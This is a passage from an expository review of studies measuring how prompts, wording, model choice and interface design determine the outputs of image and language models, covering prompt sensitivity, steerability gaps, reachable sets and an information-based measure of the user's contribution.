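An older experiment divided an improvement in average results instead of a variance. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to recreate a target picture with an image generator (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024). They randomly assigned the 1,893 participants in their analysis to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Each participant saw one of 15 targets and had to write at least ten prompts. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which reduced the effect of chance.

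People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on the similarity scale than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24 percent longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the gain over DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
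| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, about 51 percent of the improvement. The researchers attribute this share to the model and the rest to users, who had adapted their prompts to what DALL-E 3 could do.

This even split depends on the order of the comparison. Changing the prompts first yields an improvement of only 0.0020, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, so the model gets about 88 percent of the credit. The two orders differ because about 0.006 of the improvement appears only when the new prompts are used with the new model. The researchers changed the model first, which credits all of this interaction to users, whereas the reverse order credits it to the model. Their order suits a company that has already upgraded and wants to know what it would lose by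 keeping its old prompts, but it doesn't establish that users caused half of the improvement.

The improvement was also small, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Between two groups of equal size, a gap of that size accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in scores. Most of the variation came from other sources, such as differences among the target pictures and among the participants.

The third group shows how an operator can reduce a user's control. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or changed a prompt's meaning, which made it harder for people to match a particular picture.

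### When different models give similar answers

Two models that both average 3.5 for originality may list the same uses for a bottle or entirely different ones. Analyzing the variance in their scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to compare the answers directly.

*Artificial Hivemind* made such comparisons for 25 models, with 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

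The lower end of that range is about the same as the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, so the averages alone don't show that the models had the same ideas. Labelling the ideas gives better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original study's models used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

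Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared people with models on the kind of task that Haase and colleagues used. They asked 102 people and seven models from different developers for creative uses of everyday objects, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, where 0 means identical. The average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models. A shared writing style explains some of the models' similarity, but they were still closer together than people when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.708 against 0.850). A system prompt that demanded novel and bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models to 0.576, still below the 0.738 between people.

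The similarity between models seems to be increasing. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same kind of task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the distance fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

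Models still differ, especially in conversation. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) collected 100 replies from each model to the same chat message. When the models saw only that message, replies from one model had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.60 for replies from different models. For a task like this, a user can get noticeably different replies to the same prompt by switching models.

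If models converge, the prompt's share of the variance will rise even if prompts have no more effect than before. Halving the variance between models in the plastic bottle study, for example, would raise the prompt's share for originality from 36 to 46 percent.

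## Separating intended influence from accidents of wording

The prompt share includes output changes that users neither intended nor could foresee, so a large share doesn't show that people get what they ask for. High sensitivity to prompt wording therefore increases the influence a study attributes to users while reducing their control over the output.

Suppose a researcher scores poems for melancholy on a scale from 1 to 10. On each of two models, E and F, asking for a sad poem instead of a plain one raises the average score by 2 points. The researcher words each request in many ways and runs each wording many times. The models differ only in how much the wording affects the score. The standard deviation between wordings is 0.5 on model E and 1.0 on model F.

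| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the choice of a sad or plain poem | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance from wording | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Variance from repeated runs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share for the prompt as a whole | 83% | 89% |
| Share for what the user asked for | 67% | 44% |

What users ask for explains much less of the variance on model F, even though the prompt's share is larger there, so the prompt's share alone is a misleading measure of how much users determine the output. The prompt shares in the plastic bottle study are ambiguous in the same way, because its ten prompts mixed small rewordings with real changes of instruction.

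### The paraphrase test

To separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of its wording, a researcher writes several paraphrases of a request, runs each one many times, and averages the scores for each paraphrase. The spread of these averages, minus the part expected from chance, shows how much wording matters. The researcher then repeats this for a request with a different instruction and compares the difference between the two sets of paraphrases with the spread within each set.

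Suppose paraphrases of "Write a poem about autumn" have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the melancholy scale. Adding "make it melancholy" raises the average by 2.0, and adding "make it slightly wistful" raises it by 0.3. If the effects of wording follow a normal distribution, two random paraphrases of the same request will differ by 2.0 or more about 0.5 percent of the time, and by 0.3 or more about 67 percent of the time.

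The researcher can conclude that asking for melancholy affects the score far more than rewording does. If a user adds this instruction and also rephrases the rest of the request, the average score should rise about 99.8 percent of the time. With "slightly wistful" instead, it should rise only about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the instruction had no effect. These figures are for averages over many runs, and both instructions would be less reliable with a single poem from each prompt because of random variation between runs.

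The shift of 0.3 could still be real. With about 44 paraphrases of each version, the researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The researcher could need far fewer paraphrases if the two versions were identical except for the instruction, because much of the effect of the surrounding words would cancel out. But even a confirmed shift of 0.3 would give an individual user little control, because an accidental change of phrasing could easily outweigh it. The test also doesn't show whether users reach a chosen goal, since an instruction that made the poems much more cheerful would pass it too.

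### Prompt formatting in 2023

Much of the concern about prompt sensitivity goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar, Choi and colleagues. They kept the words of each prompt and changed only its layout, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and whether answer options had letters or numerals. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B, which was a small model even in 2023.

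A spread exaggerates what a typical user would notice, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest scores and tends to grow as researchers try more layouts. For ten normally distributed scores, the spread averages about three standard deviations, so the median spread corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points.

Users could use such effects to control a model's output if they learned which layouts work well, but layouts that helped one model often didn't help another. Asking a model for advice may not solve this. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will be most effective.

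### Evidence from 2026

*Brittlebench*, from March 2026, tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers altered benchmark questions in four ways: they removed words or introduced typos or odd spacing; padded the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines; added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal; and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

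| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Paraphrasing, the alteration most like people putting a request in their own words, did little harm except to GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The typos were more frequent than in most people's typing, since the default setting gave each word a 50 percent chance of being altered. The researchers acknowledge that harsher alterations would automatically increase the measured sensitivity.

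In April 2026, Messing found much less sensitivity on MMLU, one of the same tests. Three models answered 200 questions under four wordings of the instructions, with eight runs of each combination at three temperatures. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across the wordings. The wordings accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance, whereas *Brittlebench* attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to its alterations.

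The gap exists partly because Messing reworded only the instructions and kept the questions and answer format the same. Messing also analyzed average scores, while *Brittlebench* counts changes in individual answers. If a rewording made ten of 100 answers go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same. Messing's analysis would then show little effect, while *Brittlebench* would count all 20 changes. The average may be enough for comparing models, but changes in individual answers matter to someone who asks only one question.

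The August 2026 study *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* tested opinions, which have no correct answer. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered ten questions from international surveys of values. The 30 versions of the system prompt each combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". For each model and question, the researchers added the standard deviation across wordings to the standard deviation across repeated runs, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, meaning that wording and chance together produced more variation than the differences between models.

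Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer for 25 of 29 alternative wordings than it gave for the reference wording.

Some of these changes may not be accidents. Blunter answers could be a reasonable response to a combative tone, and one version included an instruction to answer as a world citizen, which plausibly implies particular values. The study compares the effect of wording with differences between models, whereas a test of users' control would compare it with the effect of a real instruction, such as a request to answer as a typical person from Japan. Because the rewordings were in the system prompt, the results are better evidence of operators' accidental influence than of users'.

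### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Rewording a question may lead a model to give the same correct answer in a different form, which a rigid scoring program marks as wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on one science test by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

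The same problem arose in Messing's study. A fifth wording, which Messing excluded from the results above, omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 percent.

*Brittlebench* is open to this objection too, because its scoring program accepts only an answer inside a specified tag. But in an analysis that leaves out questions whose answers the program couldn't extract, typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. In programming tasks, models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run, a problem that more lenient scoring would not fix.

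Better evidence comes from tasks with only a few permitted answers, where a scorer has little room for misreading. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other texts. Each model judged every item under two wordings of the instructions and also received the identical prompt again. When the models judged whether a statement was true, rewording reduced their agreement with themselves by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. When they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the extra reduction was 18.1 points. Much of that difference is due to the wider scale, since the figure fell to 7.4 points when the ratings were grouped into high and low.

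Hua and colleagues' data also show that average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change. When people checked the responses, only 73 percent of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all twelve templates. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the figure was 52 percent. Rigid scoring probably explains many of the largest swings in average accuracy, but wording still affects individual answers and matters more when the task calls for judgment.

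Users can reduce some of this sensitivity by being more explicit. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) found that full instructions produced better and less variable results than minimal prompts. Adding worked examples removed most of the sensitivity caused by underspecifying the task.

### Common errors

The paraphrase test fails if the paraphrases don't mean the same thing. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers withdrew, one wording reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so judges that gave consistent verdicts appeared to contradict themselves. The cultural study at first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model refused to answer the survey's original question about how important God is. Restoring the original wording cut that question's median ratio of noise to between-model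 differences from 1.45 to 0.95.

Software that measures similarity of meaning isn't enough to check that two prompts ask for the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found that higher similarity between two prompts did not predict closer agreement between the resulting judgments. The researchers also asked people whether each pair of prompts required the same task, which is a more direct test. Creative requests are especially hard to paraphrase, because "sad" and "mournful" may call for slightly different poems.

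Another error is to run each wording only once, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt is identical. In *JudgeSense*, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 62.8 percent of the time under two wordings and 63.0 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly. Claude Haiku's ratings matched 99.8 percent of the time on identical prompts and 79.2 percent on reworded ones, so most of its inconsistency on reworded prompts came from the wording. Wording may still affect the DeepSeek model, because that much random variation could hide the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases in which a model's answers to identical prompts match less than 90 percent of the time.

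The scorer can also be sensitive to wording. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Language models judging the same material scored 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but averaged only 0.24 or 0.40 when it was reworded (the paper gives both figures). Ten human annotators given the same rewordings scored 0.80. For one question-answering test, changing the judge's instructions altered 43 percent of the positions in a ranking of four models.

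Keeping the scorer's instructions fixed makes results comparable, but the results still depend on how those instructions are worded. A researcher can instead average the scores from several wordings of the instructions. On one of Subasic and colleagues' datasets, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.54. If the scorer sees the user's prompt next to the output, the researcher should also pair one output with several paraphrases of the prompt. Any change in the score then comes from the scorer, because the output is the same each time.

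## Testing whether users can get the output they want

The paraphrase test doesn't show whether users reach a chosen goal. Researchers can test that only if they know the goal, so *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) gives people one.

### Two ways to fall short

A user may miss out on the picture they want because the model can't make it, or because they can't find a prompt that leads the model to it. Suppose a user would give their ideal picture 10 points. The best picture the model can produce would earn 8, and the one the user ends up with earns 5. Vafa and colleagues split the shortfall of 5 points as follows:

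ideal − obtained = (ideal − best producible) + (best producible − obtained)

10 − 5 = (10 − 8) + (8 − 5)

The equation always holds, because it subtracts the score of the best producible picture and then adds it back. The 2 points are the producibility gap, which comes from the limits of what the model can make. The 3 points are the steerability gap, the difference in score between the picture the user got and the best one the model could have made for them. New training data might shrink the producibility gap, but shrinking the steerability gap may require a different interface. Both gaps depend on what the user wants, so a figure for a whole model has to be an average over many users and goals.

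In ordinary use, nobody knows how good a picture the model could produce. When Jahani and colleagues asked people to recreate pictures from stock-image sites, a poor match could have meant either that DALL-E couldn't make the picture or that the person couldn't get DALL-E to make it. Vafa and colleagues instead ask people to recreate a picture using the same model that produced it. The model can make this picture, so the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the goal and the user's result is part of the steerability gap.

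### Recreating a model's own pictures

The researchers tested ten text-to-image models. They created goal images by prompting each model with captions drawn at random from a large collection. Participants had five attempts to recreate each goal image, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. The 277 participants generated 2,770 pictures for 554 goal images, and other people then compared the pictures with the goals.

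These raters found 60 percent of the recreations unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27 percent and very satisfied with 10 percent. Repeated attempts helped a little. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent. The figure ranged from 51 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74 percent for Photon Flash.

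Poor descriptions explain only part of the failure. Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture the model made from it. They chose the goal for 54 percent of first attempts and 62 percent of fifth attempts. If a model followed its prompts closely, raters should usually choose its picture instead. So people often described the goal reasonably well, but the model drew something else.

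Participants didn't know which seed had produced the goal image. In a follow-up survey on the eight models that accept a seed, letting people choose the seed made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, since one of the Stable Diffusion models accepts more than four billion seeds.

Participants had to match one particular picture, which is stricter than what most everyday requests require. Someone who needs a picture of a dog for a slide, for example, will accept many different dogs. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users are disappointed.

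### Skill and extra tries

A person who makes five pictures and keeps the best will probably improve on the first one, even without learning anything. Vafa and colleagues measured this improvement with DreamSim, software designed to judge image similarity as people do. On average, a participant's best attempt scored 23 percent higher than the first.

To test how much of this gain depended on knowing the goal, the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's first prompt and asked for more detailed variations. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor any of the generated pictures. When it had as many rewrites as the participants, the best resulting picture achieved 52 percent of the participants' improvement. With 20 rewrites, the figure was 87 percent.

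Someone who knew nothing about the goal beyond the first prompt could therefore have achieved about half of the users' improvement. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts without seeing the goal, but the researchers still compared the resulting pictures with the goal to find the best one, as a real user would have to. The 52 percent also doesn't measure luck alone, because GPT-4o may be better than most people at adding plausible detail to a prompt.

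### Headlines instead of pictures

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style to produce a goal headline. A participant saw both headlines and had five attempts to get the same rewrite. Participants could use words from the original headline but not from the goal, so that they couldn't just tell the model to repeat it. The study had 62 participants and 118 goal headlines.

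Raters were very satisfied with only 17 or 18 percent of the results (the paper's text and table give different figures). In 47 percent of cases, they judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first, which is no better than chance. The ban on words from the goal makes these results hard to apply to everyday use, where a person who wants the word "bombshell" in a headline can normally type it.

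### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

If users have trouble describing what they want, they may do better by choosing from examples. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4. After an initial prompt, the system showed two variations of the current picture, and the user picked one or kept the current picture. The system made the variations by slightly changing the numbers from which the model generates the image.

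In one version, the size of these changes was random. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train the system when to suggest large changes and when to suggest small ones. They trained it with simulated users who always chose the variation closest to their goal. The table shows how often the final picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity.

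| Method | Everyday images: closer | Everyday images: gain | Geometric tiles: closer | Geometric tiles: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing among random variations | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing among learned variations | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The average gain from learned suggestions was more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts. Part of the advantage probably comes from the option to keep the current picture. Someone who rewrites a prompt always gets a new picture, which may be worse, and the comparison uses the last one. Reinforcement learning also trained the suggestions to raise the same similarity score that the researchers used to measure success. But random variations, which had no such training, also beat rewriting, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on training for that score.

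### Newer image editors

The ten image models in the main study date from 2022 to 2024. By October 2026, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) was comparing much newer systems, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Nano Banana 2, which can edit an existing picture. A user who likes everything except the colour of a hat can ask to change only that, whereas each new prompt in the study by Vafa and colleagues produced a new picture.

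*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini et al., 2026) tested whether such corrections help. An AI model playing the user saw a target image and gave an image editor up to ten instructions for recreating it, looking at the result after each one. The 140 targets included charts, geometric diagrams and photographs. With Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana as the editor, the pictures became more similar to the target over successive turns. With GPT-Image-1.5, the average change was close to zero or negative. When GPT-5.2 gave the instructions to GPT-Image-1.5, the final picture was worse than the first in roughly a third of cases.

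The instructor's skill affected the final result more than the choice of editor did. Final pictures scored about one point higher on a ten-point scale when GPT-5.2 gave the instructions than when the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B did. When Hakimov and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to very short instructions, the pictures improved more visibly from first to last, but the final ones scored lower than with longer instructions. A large improvement can therefore mean that the first attempt was poor, which is a reason to report final quality too.

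These results come mostly from AI judges, whose choices between the first and last pictures agreed only weakly with people's choices. People rated only the pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-Image-1.5, so no human ratings confirm the improvement with Gemini. The editors also did not generate the targets, so the scores combine the producibility and steerability gaps.

Another problem is that repeated editing may change things the user wanted to keep. On one three-turn test, *VINCIE* (2025) reports that GPT Image 1's consistency score fell from 0.805 to 0.666, while its score for following instructions stayed at about 0.29. According to *ACEdit* (2026), most editing tests are too short to show how unwanted changes build up. Its own test uses ten edits in a row and scores the requested changes separately from the unrequested ones. Both scores are necessary because a model could avoid all unrequested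 changes by returning the picture unaltered.

Evidence from people using a recent editor is mostly qualitative. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), participants creating textures with Nano Banana praised its control over details when they could state clearly what they wanted, but their main difficulty was finding the words to do so. None of these studies repeats the test by Vafa and colleagues with people and a current editor, so the 60 percent figure may be far too pessimistic for the systems people use now.

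### Missing the target and changing other things

Unrequested changes also occur in text. Someone who asks for a more difficult version of a paragraph may get one that is also much more formal. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure this by scoring texts from 0 to 1 on features such as reading difficulty and formality. These scores are the coordinates of the source text, the user's goal and the model's output, and the steering error is the straight-line distance from the goal to the output.

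In this invented example, the user wants a text that is harder to read but equally formal.

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Goal | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The output is 0.1 short of the goal on difficulty and 0.3 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Chang and colleagues divide this error into two parts, both of which are ideally zero. Miscalibration is the error in the direction of the request, divided by the distance the user asked for. Here it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because the model covered 80 percent of the requested increase. Orthogonality is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total distance the text moved. The text moved by 0.4 on difficulty and 0.3 on formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

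Another output might leave formality at 0.4 but raise difficulty only to 0.38. Its steering error would also be 0.32, but its miscalibration would be 0.64 and its orthogonality zero. The user could reasonably ask for more of the same, but the formal version needs a different kind of correction. When a request involves several features, the same calculation uses the straight line from the source to the goal.

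Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 2,048 requests to rewrite news stories, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. They measured word count, variety of vocabulary, difficulty and formality. Each request asked for changes to three of these features, such as "slightly more formal", and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

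For Llama 3.3 70B, the median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen feature levels. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, a value at which a text changes about as much in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size but only slightly better at avoiding side effects. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama also tended to make it more formal. Its error was 0.535 for requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, and 0.404 for requests to move them in the same direction.

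Some of this error comes from the test. A word like "slightly" is vague, although the researchers scored the results in broad bands to allow for this. They also gave unusual combinations of features as much weight as common ones, so people who mostly make common requests may see less error. The prompts followed a fixed template, so the results don't show what a person could achieve by reading the output and asking again.

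The models could often produce better texts than they usually did. When the researchers generated four answers from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one closest to the goal, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for a single answer from GPT-4.1. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, part of the error was a steerability gap, because the model could already produce the better answers. Each further doubling of the number of answers reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

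Retraining helped more. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning cut Llama 3.1 8B's average error from 0.300 to 0.119. Its average orthogonality hardly changed, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's figure looks better than it should because the model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2 percent of cases, which avoids side effects but does nothing the user asked for.

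Precise goals may be especially hard to reach. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares methods for steering language models towards traits of language and personality, and finds that the methods work less well as the goal becomes more specific. Its tests cover one trait and one turn at a time.

### How far prompts can shift a model

A researcher can also measure how far prompts move a model from its usual behaviour, without setting a target. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) did this for 32 traits and opinions, such as agreeableness and narcissism, in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They put statements expressing a trait into the system prompt as principles for the model to follow, then showed it other statements about the same trait and asked whether it would say each one.

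Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80 percent of the time without any such principles. One agreeable principle raises the figure to 90 percent, and one disagreeable principle lowers it to 30 percent. The steerability index is the shift in the intended direction, as a fraction of the distance between always agreeable and never agreeable. Here it is 0.1 in the positive direction and 0.5 in the negative direction. The researchers compare whole probability distributions instead of single percentages, but the calculation has the same form. The index can be below zero because a prompt sometimes moves a model the wrong way.

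Models usually shifted further in the negative direction than in the positive. For Llama 3 8B, a single principle produced an average shift of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. Adding more principles generally increased the shift.

Models can show this asymmetry without resisting positive principles, because they may have less room to move up than down. The model in the example starts at 80 percent, so it can rise by at most 0.2 but fall by as much as 0.8. Miehling and colleagues call this room the steering capacity. As shares of this capacity, the two shifts are much closer, at 50 percent upwards and about 63 percent downwards. A negative shift can also be an improvement, as when it makes a model less narcissistic.

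The study covers only six small models from around 2024, and their yes-or-no answers may differ from how they behave in conversation. The principles were in the system prompt, so the indices mainly measure the operator's power. Larger shifts also score higher, so a model that swings from one extreme to the other would score highly even though it would serve a user who wants a slightly more agreeable assistant badly.

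### Outputs that some prompt can reach

A more basic question, from control theory (the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats), is whether any input at all can produce a given result. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this question to language models and defines the reachable set for a starting text as all the outputs that some added prompt would make the model produce. The definition assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random.

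Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a prompt to make a chosen output more likely. They tried to make three models, the largest being Falcon-40B, continue Wikipedia passages with a particular token. At least 97 percent of the time, a prompt of up to ten tokens could make the model produce the token that actually came next in the passage. For tokens drawn from the 75 that a model ranked most likely, the figure was at least 85 percent. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

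A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search is inconclusive because a better one might succeed. The results therefore show that short prompts had great influence over these early models. They are weak evidence of how much control users have, since the algorithm could choose strings of nonsense. The experiments also tested only the next token, while users usually care about whole answers.

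### A guarantee from random prompts

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that tests the kinds of prompt a researcher expects people to use. It runs prompts drawn at random from a chosen collection and records which results appear. Suppose the researcher is measuring formality, divided into ten bands from very casual to very formal. If at least 5 percent of random prompts produce output in a given band, the chance that m prompts all miss it is at most 0.95ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of up to ten such bands is then at most 10 × 0.95ᵐ, which is just under 5 percent with 104 prompts.

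In general, for N bands, a minimum probability p and an accepted risk of error δ, the required number of prompts is:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The formula works for any model, including one that makes random draws or whose internal workings are secret. If a band never appears in the sample, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of prompts like these lead to it. This doesn't prove that the band is impossible to reach, since an expert might know an unusual prompt that gets there every time. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a different collection of prompts or another way of measuring formality.

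Cheng and colleagues call a model controllable over a range of results if users can reach every result in that range from any starting conversation. In practice, they accept results that users can reach from most starting conversations, for example 90 percent. They estimate this set by repeating the test from many starting conversations and keeping the results that appear every time. A second theorem gives the number of starting conversations needed to limit the results wrongly included in the set.

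In one experiment, researchers asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality, then told the models after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too casual. None could cover the full range of formality within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

Cheng and colleagues also measure calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request, because a model can cover the full range of outputs without giving users what they ask for. For example, it could write casual text whenever a user asks for formal text, and the reverse. In the setting with examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion weights, tested without examples, was off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random levels of formality.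 Some tasks were much easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an even or odd number.

Image models did worse. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, a version of Flux, had a median error of about 3.5 objects. Control over an object's location was even worse. The models tested are small or older, so these results may not hold for the best models of late 2026, but the method would work on those too.

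*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes adding automatic controllers that monitor a model as it runs and correct its behaviour. Such a controller could make outputs more predictable without giving users more control. If the operator sets the controller's target, a more controllable model could follow the operator's wishes more closely and the user's less closely.

### A perfectly steerable model with one output

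The steerability gap can be zero even when the prompt has no effect on the output. If a model always produced the same picture of a red barn, the goal in the test by Vafa and colleagues would be that picture, and every participant would recreate it on the first attempt. The gap would be zero for any other goal too, because the barn would still be the best picture the model could produce.

Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. When they restricted the model to a single seed, participants came closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching pictures taken from other image models, so its producibility gap grew. They therefore recommend always reporting both gaps. The barn model's failure shows up directly in other measures. Its steerability index would be zero, because no prompt changes its behaviour, and its reachable set would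 contain only one picture.

A model that can produce a huge range of outputs can still satisfy users who determine little of the result. Suppose one person asks for "a fox logo" and is happy with any competent drawing of a fox. Another describes the fox's pose, the thickness of the lines and the exact shade of orange, and gets exactly that. Both have a steerability gap of zero because both got what they wanted. But the second user specified much of the drawing, while the model's defaults and random sampling determined nearly everything about the first user's. A model whose defaults match popular taste can therefore score well with users who specify very little.

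The recreation test has the same limitation. A participant who reproduces a goal image exactly has shown impressive control, but only had to describe a composition and colours that came from the model's first picture. Someone who steers by choosing between variations the system generates contributes only those choices.

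## Measuring how much information the user supplied

Xie and colleagues proposed the human contribution ratio in 2024 and have since revised it. The ratio depends on how much of the output's surprisal a person's input removes, so it can distinguish the two people who wanted a fox logo. Calculating it requires the input, the output and the model, but no record of the user's goal.

### Two probabilities for the same text

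Call the user's input x and the finished text y. The model gives the text one probability without the input, P(y), and another with it, P(y|x). Each probability has a surprisal:

S(y) = log₂(1/P(y)) and S(y|x) = log₂(1/P(y|x))

The first minus the second is the number of bits the input removes, and dividing by the first gives the ratio:

ratio = (S(y) − S(y|x)) / S(y)

To calculate how much information the user supplied, a researcher runs the finished text through the model twice, once with the prompt in front and once without, generating no new text. For each pass, the researcher converts the probability the model gave each token in the text to bits and adds up the bits.

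Suppose a text of 200 tokens carries 600 bits alone and 420 bits given the prompt. The prompt removes 180 bits, so the ratio is 180/600, or 0.30. The other 420 bits come from details that the prompt left open. Removing 180 bits makes this exact text about 10⁵⁴ times more likely, but it is still very unlikely.

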